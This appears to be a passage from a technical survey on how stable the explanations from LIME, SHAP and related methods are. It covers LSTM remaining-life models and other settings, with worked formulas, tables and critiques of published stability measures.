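The French group applied the Seville method of perturbing segments to recurrent models. In *Effet de la complexité du réseau LSTM sur l’explicabilité en Maintenance Prédictive*, Ndao, Youness and colleagues (2024) asked whether a deeper LSTM is harder to explain. They used FD004, a part of the older C-MAPSS data in which engines fly under six operating conditions. They started with one layer of 64 units and added layers one at a time, up to four. Five times at each depth, they explained predictions for a sample of 20 engines and computed eight measures of explanation quality.

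They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Learning to Explain (L2X). L2X trains a second network to select, for each input, the subset $S$ of features that has the highest mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$ with the black box's prediction $Y$. Mutual information measures how much knowing the selected features reduces uncertainty about the prediction. Because it is too hard to compute directly, L2X trains another model to estimate the prediction from the selected features alone, and trains the selector to choose features that make this estimate more accurate. After training, the selector can explain a new window without perturbing it thousands of times.

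Identity and separability are 1.0 for all three methods at all four depths, with no variation between repetitions. The table shows the stability scores (mean ± standard deviation) next to the prediction errors.

| Layers | RMSE (cycles) | S-score | LIME stability | SHAP stability | L2X stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.58 | 832.8 | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| 2 | 9.88 | 445.6 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
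| 3 | 10.56 | 479.7 | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 10.22 | 515.5 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.09 | 0.98 ± 0.04 |

RMSE is the root-mean-square error. NASA's S-score penalizes overestimates of remaining life more than underestimates, because expecting too much of an engine is worse than expecting too little. In Solís-Martín and colleagues' version, predicting 20 cycles too many adds $e^{20/10}-1\approx6.4$ points to the score, and predicting 20 too few adds $e^{20/13}-1\approx3.7$. The two-layer network is best by both measures.

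The stability scores are far higher than the 0.554 that LIME reached on the convolutional network, but they probably measure a different quantity. Ndao and colleagues require a correlation above zero for every engine, so their score is likely the share of engines that meet this requirement. An average correlation of 1.00 would mean that the engines and their explanations were in exactly the same order every time, which is hard to believe for a method based on sampling. The standard deviations also fit this reading. For example, four repetitions at 100% and one at 90% give 0.98 ± 0.04.

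Such a share is a lenient measure because even a very weak positive correlation passes. If the lists include the engine's distance to itself, as the printed formula again suggests, an engine compared with 19 others passes at any true correlation above −0.17. LIME's near-perfect shares are therefore compatible with the weak correlations in the Seville study.

If the scores are shares of 20 engines, LIME fails about 4 of 400 checks across the four depths and SHAP fails about 28. LIME also had the higher stability score on the hard disks. But SHAP's failures are not independent, and the large deviation at two layers suggests that one or two bad repetitions account for most of the failures there.

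The scores also don't show an effect of depth. SHAP's lowest average stability, 0.88, is for the most accurate network. The standard deviation over five repetitions is 0.16, which gives a standard error of about 0.07, so this average is only about one standard error below the score for a single layer. This is weak evidence that more accurate models are harder to explain consistently, and LIME's stability on the same network is 1.00.

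### Two measures that never vary

A score that is 1.0 in all twelve cells cannot rank LIME, SHAP and L2X or show whether a fourth layer helps or harms. It also cannot be correlated with prediction error, because it does not vary. Ndao and colleagues recognised this and left identity and separability out of the rest of the analysis. They wrote that the two measures generally equal 1 because of how they are defined.

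For identity, this is literally true if the group applied the formula to a list of different engines, because the formula then compares each explanation only with itself. If the group instead explained each window twice, the score of 1.0 for LIME and Kernel SHAP implies that the random draws were fixed, as in the Seville results with zeros. The paper does not state the replacement value or how the group handled random seeds, so readers cannot tell which procedure produced the score.

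Separability compares the explanations for different engines, but attributions with many decimals rarely match exactly, so they pass almost automatically. With 20 engines, there are also only 190 pairs in which a match could occur.

Constant scores are harmless when reported separately, but they distort averages. For the engine data, Solís-Martín and colleagues also give a total, the plain average of their eight measures. Separability adds 0.125 to almost every total. Identity adds 0.125 to the totals of methods that used no fresh random numbers and nothing to the others. SHAP's total is 0.637 with zeros and 0.421 with the segment mean, and identity accounts for more than half of the difference.

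### Five companion measures

Both groups added five measures to Honegger's three, most of which involve altering the input and measuring how the prediction error changes. Here $p$ is the model's error on the original window, and $e$ is its error after the features that are unimportant according to the explanation are removed.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | Remove features from the most to the least important and take the area under the curve of errors |
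| Coherence | $\lvert p-e\rvert$ |
| Completeness | $e/p$ |
| Congruence | Standard deviation of coherence over the windows |
| Acumen | Perturb the important features, explain again, and see where they now rank |

Selectivity is the measure most relevant to faithfulness because it tests whether the top-ranked features affect the prediction. The other measures are hard to use, partly because the two groups disagree about which scores are good.

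Researchers disagree on whether coherence should be high or low. Removing features that really are unimportant should leave the error nearly unchanged, so a low value ought to be good. Ndao and colleagues read it that way and also prefer a low congruence, but Solís-Martín and colleagues treat the highest value as the best for both. Solís-Martín and colleagues name Grad-CAM the overall winner, a method that uses the gradients in a convolutional layer and so does not apply to an ordinary LSTM. On the engine data, they credit it with the highest score on five of eight measures. Two of these are coherence and congruence, on which Grad-CAM comes last if low values are better. On two more, separability and identity, it shares perfect scores with other methods, including LIME with zeros. The fifth is stability, on which Grad-CAM's 0.653 is clearly the highest. By the study's own total, LIME with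 zeros comes first on both the engines (0.683 against 0.638 for Grad-CAM) and the batteries.

Acumen is the Seville group's own invention. For $M$ important features out of $N$ it equals

$$1-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_a(f_i)}{N}$$

where $p_a(f_i)$ is the position of feature $f_i$ in the new ranking, counted from the least important. The idea is that a feature should lose its importance once its content has been destroyed. Suppose two of 100 features are important and fall to positions 3 and 5. Acumen is then 0.96. If they stay at the top, in positions 99 and 100, it is 0.005, and if they land at random, it is about 0.5. SHAP scores 0.501 to 0.505 on the engine data with noise or the segment mean, which is what a random ranking would score.

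In the French papers, an important feature must remain important after the perturbation, which is the opposite of the Seville paper's requirement, yet a high acumen is still good. This is consistent only if one counts positions from the most important feature. With one LSTM layer, acumen is 0.42 for SHAP and 0.07 for LIME, and the group counts this in SHAP's favour. If the group's software counts positions as the Seville paper does, LIME's low score means that its important features stayed important, and LIME would be the better method by the group's own description.

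Ndao and colleagues conclude that SHAP gives the best explanations on five of the eight measures: coherence, congruence, selectivity, acumen and completeness. However, the figures they cite are SHAP's best at any network depth. With two or more layers, LIME and SHAP have the same coherence (0.22) and congruence (0.26). On completeness, SHAP does better with one or two layers and LIME with three or four. SHAP has a consistent advantage only on acumen and selectivity. For acumen, it is unclear whether a higher or lower score is better, and for selectivity, the advantage shrinks from 0.06 with one layer to 0.01 with four.

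Selectivity is also the only measure with a visible trend, rising from 0.58 to 0.78 for LIME and from 0.64 to 0.79 for SHAP as the network grows from one layer to four. Coherence, congruence and completeness get worse for SHAP at the same time. The group also used a factor analysis, which summarises how measures vary together, and found that stability, acumen and selectivity lie along one axis while coherence and congruence lie along another. Because some measures point in opposite directions on the second axis, they concluded that an explanation cannot be faithful, precise and robust at once. That conclusion is too strong, because the analysis shows only that some scores tended to move in opposite directions in one small experiment.

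### Smoothing, window length and a cap on remaining life

An LSTM's explanations might also depend on how the data is prepared before training. In *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ndao, Youness and colleagues used 14 of the 21 sensors on the same FD004 engines and varied the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ (smaller values give more weight to older readings), the window length (20 to 60 cycles) and a cap on the target. With a cap of 100, an engine with 180 cycles left counts as having 100; this focuses training on the period when wear becomes visible. They trained a single-layer LSTM for each of the 120 combinations of four $\alpha$ values, six window lengths and five caps.

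The chosen settings were $\alpha=0.5$, a window of 40 cycles and a cap of 100, which gave an RMSE of 10.14. Another combination had a lower RMSE of 9.84 but a much worse S-score. Errors under different caps are not quite comparable, since a lower cap narrows the range of possible errors if it applies to the test data.

For engine 20, the three methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction. LIME's top sensors were T50, Ps30, W31 and T24. SHAP's were BPR, htBleed, W31 and W32, and L2X's were T30, T50 and NRc. LIME and SHAP shared only W31, which measures a flow of cooling air, and SHAP and L2X had no top sensors in common. A mechanic using these explanations would look at different parts of the engine depending on the method.

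The stability score reflects none of this. It is 1.00 for all three methods under the chosen settings and hardly changes with smoothing or the cap. Ndao and colleagues take this as a sign that some measures miss variations in quality that others detect. If the score is again the share of engines with a positive correlation, it is already at its maximum and cannot show an improvement. It also would not change if an engine's correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The study left identity and separability for later work.

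The group again looked for relationships among the measures and reported that coherence and congruence contrast with completeness and acumen. In this paper, low values are better for coherence and congruence, while high values are better for completeness and acumen, so a negative correlation between the two pairs means that all four measures are consistent about which explanations are better. Stability, however, sometimes moves in the opposite direction from completeness and acumen, which is a conflict because high values are supposed to be good for all three.

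The chosen settings are the same as those of the single-layer network in the study of depth, down to the number of units and the dropout rate. The two papers therefore allow a rough check on how well such results repeat:

| Single-layer LSTM | Preprocessing study | Depth study |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10.14 | 13.58 |
| Stability: LIME, SHAP, L2X | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.96 |
| Selectivity: LIME, SHAP, L2X | 0.65, 0.68, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.59 |
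| Acumen: LIME, SHAP, L2X | 0.08, 0.41, 0.03 | 0.07, 0.42, 0.04 |
| Completeness: LIME, SHAP, L2X | 0.83, 0.83, 0.58 | 0.14, 0.42, 0.38 |

The acumen results repeat almost exactly, but the completeness results do not repeat at all, and LIME falls from a tie for first place to last. An unreported difference, for instance in the sensors or the sampled engines, may explain this.

In the depth study, adding a second layer seemed to reduce the RMSE from 13.58 to 9.88. But a one-layer network in the preprocessing study had an RMSE of 10.14, which is better than the networks with three and four layers. Since the depth study includes only one network for each depth, most of the apparent benefit of the second layer could come from an unlucky training run of the one-layer network. The differences between explanations at different depths could also come from chance variation between training runs. Several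 networks of each depth would have to be trained to separate this variation from the effect of depth.

### Later work in 2025

Ndao, Youness and colleagues (2025) studied both questions together in a journal article, *Improving predictive maintenance*, using the same three explanation methods and eleven measures grouped under five properties. They found no significant correlation between the complexity of the LSTM and the quality of the explanations. SHAP often gave the better explanations when the preprocessing was well chosen, though the number of layers noticeably affected their precision. In their earlier study of depth, they listed stability among the measures of precision, and there too SHAP's scores varied more with depth than LIME's.

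The Seville group also moved on to recurrent models. In *DiffLIME* (2025), Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz tried to make LIME's replacements more realistic. They trained a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic signals step by step, to generate the perturbed windows. Their data were bearing vibrations, which they classified by fault with a convolutional network and an LSTM.

They reported coherence, selectivity and stability, but not identity or separability. The stability measure differs from the one in their 2023 study, which was a correlation. Here lower values are better, and one score is 1.035, which is too high for a correlation. For the LSTM, the stability score fell from 0.652 with ordinary LIME to 0.307 with DiffLIME on one set of bearings, and from 0.572 to 0.309 on the other. TS-MULE, which replaces whole segments as the 2023 study did, scored 0.350 and 0.450.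 More realistic perturbations thus seem to make LIME's explanations of an LSTM more consistent, but each explanation takes about one second instead of less than a fifth of a second.

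## Measuring how much explanations vary between runs, 2020 to 2026

The identity check is coarse because a change in the sixth decimal place and a reversed ranking both count as failures, although only the reversed ranking would mislead an engineer.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, illustrate what a score of 0% can mean in practice. They ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data, with 1,000 perturbed samples per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their ranking varied between runs. Several groups have proposed graded measures of repeat-run variation, which is how much the explanation of a fixed input changes when the method is run again.

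### Comparing the selected features

The simplest measures look only at which features an explanation contains. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, include one in LEAF, their Python toolkit for evaluating explanations. Let $\Phi_a$ be the set of $K$ features that run $a$ selects, out of $R$ runs. LEAF's "reiteration similarity" is the average Jaccard similarity over pairs of runs:

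$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|\Phi_a\cap\Phi_b|}{|\Phi_a\cup\Phi_b|}$$

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, had already proposed the Variables Stability Index, or VSI, which divides the number of shared features by $K$ instead:

$$\text{VSI}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|\Phi_a\cap\Phi_b|}{K}$$

If two explanations of four features each share three, their Jaccard similarity, which LEAF uses, is 3/5 and their VSI is 3/4. A score of 0.7 therefore indicates more agreement on LEAF's scale than on the VSI's.

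Both measures reward long explanations. Two random choices of $K$ features out of $d$ have an average VSI of $K/d$, which is 0.4 for four features out of ten and 0.8 for eight out of ten. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, use a measure that corrects for this, called stability by subset:

$$1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i^2}{\frac Kd\left(1-\frac Kd\right)}$$

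$s_i^2$ is the sample variance of a list with a 1 for each run that selects feature $i$ and a 0 for each run that does not. If every run selects the same features, all the variances are zero and the score is 1. Random selections score 0 on average, and subsets that overlap less than this have negative scores. Velmurugan and colleagues incorrectly describe a score of 0 as no similarity.

The table compares the measures for three invented changes between two runs. The model has ten features, and each explanation shows the top four. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two runs' scores for all ten features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages this correlation over pairs of LIME runs.

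| Change between the runs | Identity | Jaccard | VSI | Stability by subset | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores change in the sixth decimal | Fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top four features reverse their order | Fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fourth and fifth features swap places | Fail | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The measures that compare sets are unaffected by the reversal but change sharply with the swap, even if the fourth and fifth features had almost equal scores. The rank correlation falls with the reversal and stays nearly perfect after the swap.

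### Comparing the scores

Two explanations can also rank the features identically but give them very different scores, so *BayLIME* (2020) combines Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, with a measure of how much each feature's score varies.

Visani and colleagues add a Coefficients Stability Index (CSI). LIME's last step is a regression, so each coefficient has a standard error, which they use to compute a 95% confidence interval. For each feature, they calculate the share of pairs of runs in which the two intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

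Coefficients can vary widely between runs even when the CSI is high. If the standard errors are correct and both runs estimate the same coefficient, the intervals overlap about 99.4% of the time, regardless of their width. A coefficient could be −0.2 in one run and 0.3 in the next, and the runs would still count as agreeing if each interval extended 0.5 in both directions. The CSI detects variation beyond what the regression predicts, but a user also needs to know how large the predicted variation is.

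Velmurugan and colleagues compare scores through stability by weight:

$$1-\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{|\mu_i|}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $i$'s score over the runs. Stability by weight depends on the unit of the prediction, because multiplying the scores by a constant multiplies their mean by that constant and their variance by its square. If every score has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the stability is 0.996. In percentage points, the same scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the stability is 0.6. The measure can therefore be used to compare two sets of LIME explanations of a failure probability, but not to compare explanations of a probability with explanations of remaining life in cycles.

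### Early results for LIME and SHAP

Visani and colleagues demonstrated their indices on a credit-scoring model with 20 features, running LIME ten times with seven features per explanation. For the same applicant, LIME gave consistent explanations with one kernel width and regression penalty but a different explanation on each call with another pair of values, so the instability depended on the settings as well as on LIME itself.

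Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP 50 times on each of 100 inputs, for four datasets and six types of model. On data with ten features, SHAP selected the same features every time. On the other three datasets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, Kernel SHAP had to sample coalitions, and its explanations varied. SHAP was slightly more stable on average, but both methods were very unstable in some cases, and the researchers concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest models to explain consistently. In a further test on neural networks, stability tended to fall, though not steadily, as the researchers added neurons and layers.

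Velmurugan and colleagues used boosted trees to predict how a case will end from event logs, which record the steps of a business process such as a loan application. They generated ten explanations per case and compared the ten highest-ranked features. SHAP scored 1.00 on both stability measures throughout. The paper does not name the SHAP estimator, but the perfect scores and running times under a second are consistent with Tree SHAP, which does not sample.

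LIME's scores depended on how the researchers turned a sequence into a table. Aggregate encoding summarises the steps so far, for example by counting how often each activity occurred. Index-based encoding gives every step its own columns, which is also what LIME's recurrent explainer does when it flattens a window. The table shows LIME's results for hospital patients with sepsis and for loan applications:

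| Encoding | Subset, sepsis | Subset, loans | Weight, sepsis | Weight, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, one model for all lengths | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Aggregate, one model per length | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Index-based, one model per length | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.30 |

The last two rows differ only in the encoding, and LIME is less stable on all four scores when each step has separate columns. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute this to the length of the input, which reached 1,654 features with index-based encoding. A fixed number of random samples covers that many dimensions sparsely, so each run fits a different linear model. LIME should have the same problem with an LSTM window of hundreds of cells.

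### k-stability

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, August 2026) uses many runs to find out how much of a single ranking a user can rely on, whereas the measures described so far compare runs with each other. For example, ranking temperature above vibration is meaningful only if the gap between their scores is large compared with the variation between runs.

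They treat each feature's score as a probability distribution and estimate it by smoothing the scores from 50 runs. The distance between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features is a continuous version of the Jaccard distance:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int\max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The distance between two features' score distributions is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. The k-stability of an explanation is the largest $k$ for which every two of the top $k$ features, ranked by mean score, are at least $l$ apart. Conti and colleagues use $l=0.9$.

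For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, they derive

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 then requires a gap of about 2.67 standard deviations. If the two scores vary independently, a single run puts such a pair in the right order about 97% of the time.

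Suppose temperature, vibration and pressure have mean scores of 10, 7 and 5, and each score has a standard deviation of 1. Temperature and vibration are 3 apart, which is enough, but vibration and pressure are only 2 apart, so $k=2$. If more samples reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, a gap of 1.34 would be enough and $k$ would be 3.

"Separability" in this work means the distance between the scores of different features within one explanation, so a method can do well on this measure but badly on Honegger's separability.

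Conti and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four tabular datasets, using 50 inputs from each and the same background data and number of samples for both methods. They report how often one method's $k$ is at least as high as the other's. The shares below follow from those figures for a random forest:

| Data | SHAP higher | Equal | LIME higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
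| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 12% | 4% |

Results for three other types of model were similar. SHAP won every comparison on the churn and diabetes data because its scores were practically the same in every run. Conti and colleagues attribute this to the large number of samples. The usual version of the diabetes data has only eight features, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate every coalition of them. The heart data usually has 13 features and the phone data 20, and SHAP's scores varied on both. This matches LEAF's finding that Kernel SHAP is deterministic only for small inputs, although SHAP still had a clear lead on the larger ones here.

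Even an accurate explainer can have a low $k$, because if a model relies equally on two sensors, their true scores are equal and sampling cannot separate them. LIME and SHAP also define importance differently, so the gaps between sensors' true scores may depend on the method. Conversely, Conti and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the same arbitrary but distinct numbers would have the highest possible $k$.

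They also describe a case in which the distance is misleading. Two features can have the same mean score but very different spreads. If one standard deviation is twelve times the other, the formula gives a distance of about 0.905, so the pair passes the threshold even though either feature is equally likely to rank above the other.

A group of features can be reliable even if the order within it is not. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest for about 60% of inputs, compared with about 30% for its top four. An engineer who only needs a list of sensors to inspect could use the group of six without trusting its order.

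### Longer event sequences

Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, provide evidence on the effect of sequence length. They used 22 datasets from event logs, with average sequence lengths from 8 to 152 events, and explained the predictions of a feed-forward network and boosted trees, neither of which is recurrent. They used an LSTM only to generate artificial sequences for their own explanation method.

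For each dataset and model, they chose ten correctly predicted cases and ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on each with ten random seeds. For each run, they added events to a set in order of importance until every case in the data with the same values on those events received the same prediction as the chosen case. The VSI measured how similar these sets were across the ten runs.

LIME's VSI fell as sequences grew longer, with a rank correlation of −0.66 for the network and −0.16 for the trees. On traffic fines, with 8 events on average, LIME scored 0.89 for the network and 0.97 for the trees. On the dataset with 152 events, it scored 0.28 for the network and 0.85 for the trees. Yaacov and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the encoded input, which grows with sequence length and the number of event types. But the network and the trees received the same encoding, so size alone cannot explain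 why LIME was less stable on the network.

The correlation for the network also depends heavily on the four related BPIC11 datasets, which have the longest sequences. Without them, it is about −0.44. The correlation may partly reflect other properties of those datasets rather than sequence length.

Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. Three of the ten it completed have more than 300 event types, and on those its VSI for the network was 0.23 to 0.34, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for LIME. However, LIME's scores on these data are about what random selection would produce, because its sets contained 76% to 89% of the events in a sequence, and two random sets that each cover 83% of a sequence share about 83% of their members. SHAP's sets contained 11% to 20% of the events, so its scores are somewhat above the level expected from random selection.

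Correcting all of LIME's scores for the network in this way, using the average size of its sets, weakens the correlation with length from −0.66 to about −0.57. Differences in explanation size therefore do not fully explain the decline. The correction is rough because set size can vary between cases and runs.

### An LSTM with dropout left on

In *Time Series Analysis using Explainable AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Malta, Silvio (2022) measured how much explanations of an LSTM's forecasts varied between runs. Silvio trained a separate model for each customer of an online gambling company to forecast the next day's deposits, and explained each forecast ten times with LIME's recurrent explainer and SHAP's DeepExplainer. To calculate the stability index, Silvio divided the standard deviation of each feature's score by its mean, took the absolute value, and averaged the results as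 a percentage. Lower values indicate more stable explanations.

| Days with deposits | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 428 | 38 |
| 100–200 | 142 | 17 |
| 200–300 | 119 | 72 |
| More than 300 | 67 | 17 |

SHAP is more stable in every group, but the index does not isolate variation between repeated runs. Silvio left dropout on during prediction to obtain a range of forecasts, so the network changed between calls. With a fixed background, DeepExplainer's variation would come only from dropout. LIME's index also includes variation from LIME's own sampling. The network took only one day of data at a time, with eight features, so the results do not show how explanations vary over a long window.

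Dividing by the mean also inflates the index when a feature's mean score is close to zero. A feature with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 adds 200 to the sum, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 10. In one of the thesis's examples, the index was 129 for SHAP and 18 for LIME, although SHAP's scores looked steadier in the plots. Silvio attributes the difference to SHAP's smaller means. Eight employees who work with payment data saw both the plots and the indices, and on average said that this information increased their trust slightly more for SHAP than for LIME.

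The index was almost uncorrelated with forecast accuracy (correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.10), so a stable explanation did not indicate that the forecast was right.

### The dispute over fixed seeds

Under Honegger's rule, a method that needs a fixed seed to repeat its explanation fails identity. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), by contrast, recommends either a fixed seed or deterministic sampling to make LIME consistent.

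Recording the random seed helps with audits. A bank that has to show how it explained a rejected loan can reproduce the explanation exactly if it has kept the seed, model, data and software. Without the seed, an auditor could not tell whether a different explanation came from sampling or from a change to the model.

Fixing the random seed hides the variation between runs without reducing it. Suppose LIME's coefficient for temperature averages 0.10 over many seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. One seed might return 0.18 every time. The identity score would then be perfect, even though the coefficient is 80% above the average. A user could also try several seeds and keep the explanation that looks best. Honegger was therefore right not to credit a method for using a fixed seed.

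*LEMON* (2021), which explains models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, measures stability by changing the random seed. It argues that when someone changes a model while debugging, differences between the old and new explanations should reflect that change and not the explainer's randomness. Using one seed for both models helps, because LIME then tests both on the same perturbed inputs. The differences might still be specific to those inputs, so a careful developer would repeat the comparison with other seeds.

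An organisation can fix and record the seed of the explanation it gives out for audit, then test stability by running the method with other seeds and reporting the spread. The spread depends on which random choices change between runs. *GLIME* (2023) explains each image with ten seeds but keeps the seed for dividing the image into patches fixed, so that the variation comes only from calculating the explanation. The equivalent for an LSTM is to switch dropout off, keep the background samples fixed and change only the explainer's seed.

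### Reducing the variation

Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise, but halving the random error usually takes four times as many. This is slow for a large network because, as *BayLIME* notes, most of LIME's running time goes into querying the model.

*S-LIME* chooses the number of samples automatically. LIME's lasso step adds features one at a time, each time picking the one most strongly correlated with what the current fit leaves unexplained. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates, and $v/n$ the estimated variance of their difference with $n$ samples. The algorithm accepts the first candidate only if

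$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 at a significance level of 5%. The factor of 2 allows for the fact that a repeated run would have random error too. If the difference reaches only half the required size with 1,000 samples, the algorithm calls for about 4,000 and starts again. Zhou and colleagues also set an upper limit, because two equally important features would otherwise keep the algorithm running indefinitely.

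Averaging several LIME runs reduces random error much as taking more samples in a single run does. Ten runs with 1,000 samples each need as many model queries as one run with 10,000. However, each short run selects its own features from less data, so the average can contain more features than any single explanation, and averaging does not remove errors that all the short runs share. Velmurugan and colleagues pooled ten explanations by keeping the features that appeared most often. In their tests, unstable explanations were no less faithful to the model after pooling, and they suggest that users could do the same if they have time.

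Changing LIME's settings can also make its coefficients more stable, but the linear model may then fit the model being explained less well around the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the settings that give the most stable explanations while keeping the linear model's fit, measured by $R^2$, good enough.

Deterministic methods eliminate variation between runs. One version of LIME replaces the random samples with training data near the input, which it finds by clustering. Visani and colleagues warn that this version can approximate the model poorly where there are few training points. For an LSTM, the deterministic option is DeepExplainer with a fixed background and dropout off, but its approximation errors are then the same on every run, so rerunning it cannot reveal them.

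## Measuring how explanations respond to small changes in a sequence, 2018 to 2026

Measures of local input stability quantify how much an explanation changes when one input changes slightly. This matters to an engineer monitoring a machine day to day, who rarely sees the same window twice and wants to know whether the explanation stays much the same when the readings change a little. Repeat-run measures can't show this because they keep the input fixed. Rank stability can't either, because it compares each window with the whole data set and uses only the order of the distances.

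### The local Lipschitz ratio

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and search for the worst case. With $e_x$ for the explanation of input $x$, their measure is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. If one neighbour at a distance of 0.1 moves the explanation by 0.3, and another at 0.05 moves it by 0.4, the ratios are 3 and 8, so $\hat L$ is at least 8. Lower values are better, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no ideal value and use the ratio only to compare methods. For data such as categories, where tiny changes make no sense, they search only real inputs within the radius.

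Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, show that this ratio is one case of a general inequality, $d(e_x,e_{x'})\le L(x)\,d(x,x')$, in which the user chooses both distances. Another case is max-sensitivity, which measures the largest change in the explanation within the radius without dividing by the distance between the inputs. They also place the older checks on a single scale, with stability between identity and separability.

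Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first applied LIME and SHAP to random forests and found pairs of almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. On handwritten digits they tested five more methods as well, and small perturbations changed LIME's explanations most. They concluded that methods like LIME, which only query the model, are less stable than methods that use its gradients. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search for the nearby input that most changed the explanation was limited to 40 calls for them, against 200 for the others. A longer search might have found larger changes for LIME and SHAP, so the true gap may be larger.

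For LIME, the ratio also includes variation between runs. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, this noise alone produces a ratio of 0.5 for a neighbour at a distance of 0.1, and 50 for one at a distance of 0.001. A search for the maximum tends to pick such close neighbours. Using the same random numbers for both inputs removes the noise, but with LIME's default binning, the explanation hardly changes while every reading stays in its quartile and can jump when one reading crosses a quartile boundary.

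*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) applied the ratio to logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough to provide reference explanations. SHAP was the most stable by this ratio. LIME appeared to be the least stable overall, but its explanations were closest to the reference ones. The test used only three noisy neighbours per input, with noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the features were standardised, a typical change was a whole standard deviation, which is not a small change.

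### When an explanation should change

The ratio treats every large change in an explanation as a fault. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the model behaves the same way on both inputs. For example, a network might predict failure from vibration when the temperature is below 90 degrees, and from oil pressure when it is above. The network may predict failure for two nearly identical windows at 89.9 and 90.1 degrees, but accurate explanations must name different sensors.

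Local accuracy also requires SHAP attributions to change when the prediction changes. If a small change in the input lowers the predicted life from 40 cycles to 20, the sum of the attributions must fall by 20.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose three measures, each the maximum over neighbours with the same predicted class. All three have the same numerator, the size of the percentage change in the attributions:

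$$\left\lVert\frac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\rVert_p$$

They differ in the denominator, which has a small minimum to prevent division by zero:

| Measure | The denominator is the change in |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | The input, as a percentage |
| Relative representation stability | The network's internal activations, as a percentage |
| Relative output stability | The network's output before its conversion to probabilities |

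Despite their names, these measures are high when explanations are unstable. In the temperature example, relative input stability is high because the input barely changes, and relative output stability is also high if the failure score stays the same. Only the representation measure allows for the reasons behind a prediction changing while the prediction stays the same, and only if the activations change when the reasons do. For an LSTM, the final hidden state would be a natural choice of activations, but its entries can also change for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

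Percentages let researchers compare methods whose attributions have different scales, but they exaggerate changes in tiny attributions. If two attributions go from (0.5, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.003), the second has risen by 200%, so the numerator is 2. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, instead divides the change by the length of the whole attribution vector, which gives 0.004. This matters for LIME because its recurrent explainer by default returns at most ten attributions per window and leaves the rest at zero. Input values near zero have the opposite effect, inflating the denominator and making an explanation look stable.

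Agarwal and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods on three tabular data sets, with 100 inputs and 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures. *T-Explainer* (2024) points out that the input and output measures also have no ideal value. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applied relative stability to recordings of human movement and calculated the input measure separately for joint positions, velocities and bones, because the network receives them as separate inputs.

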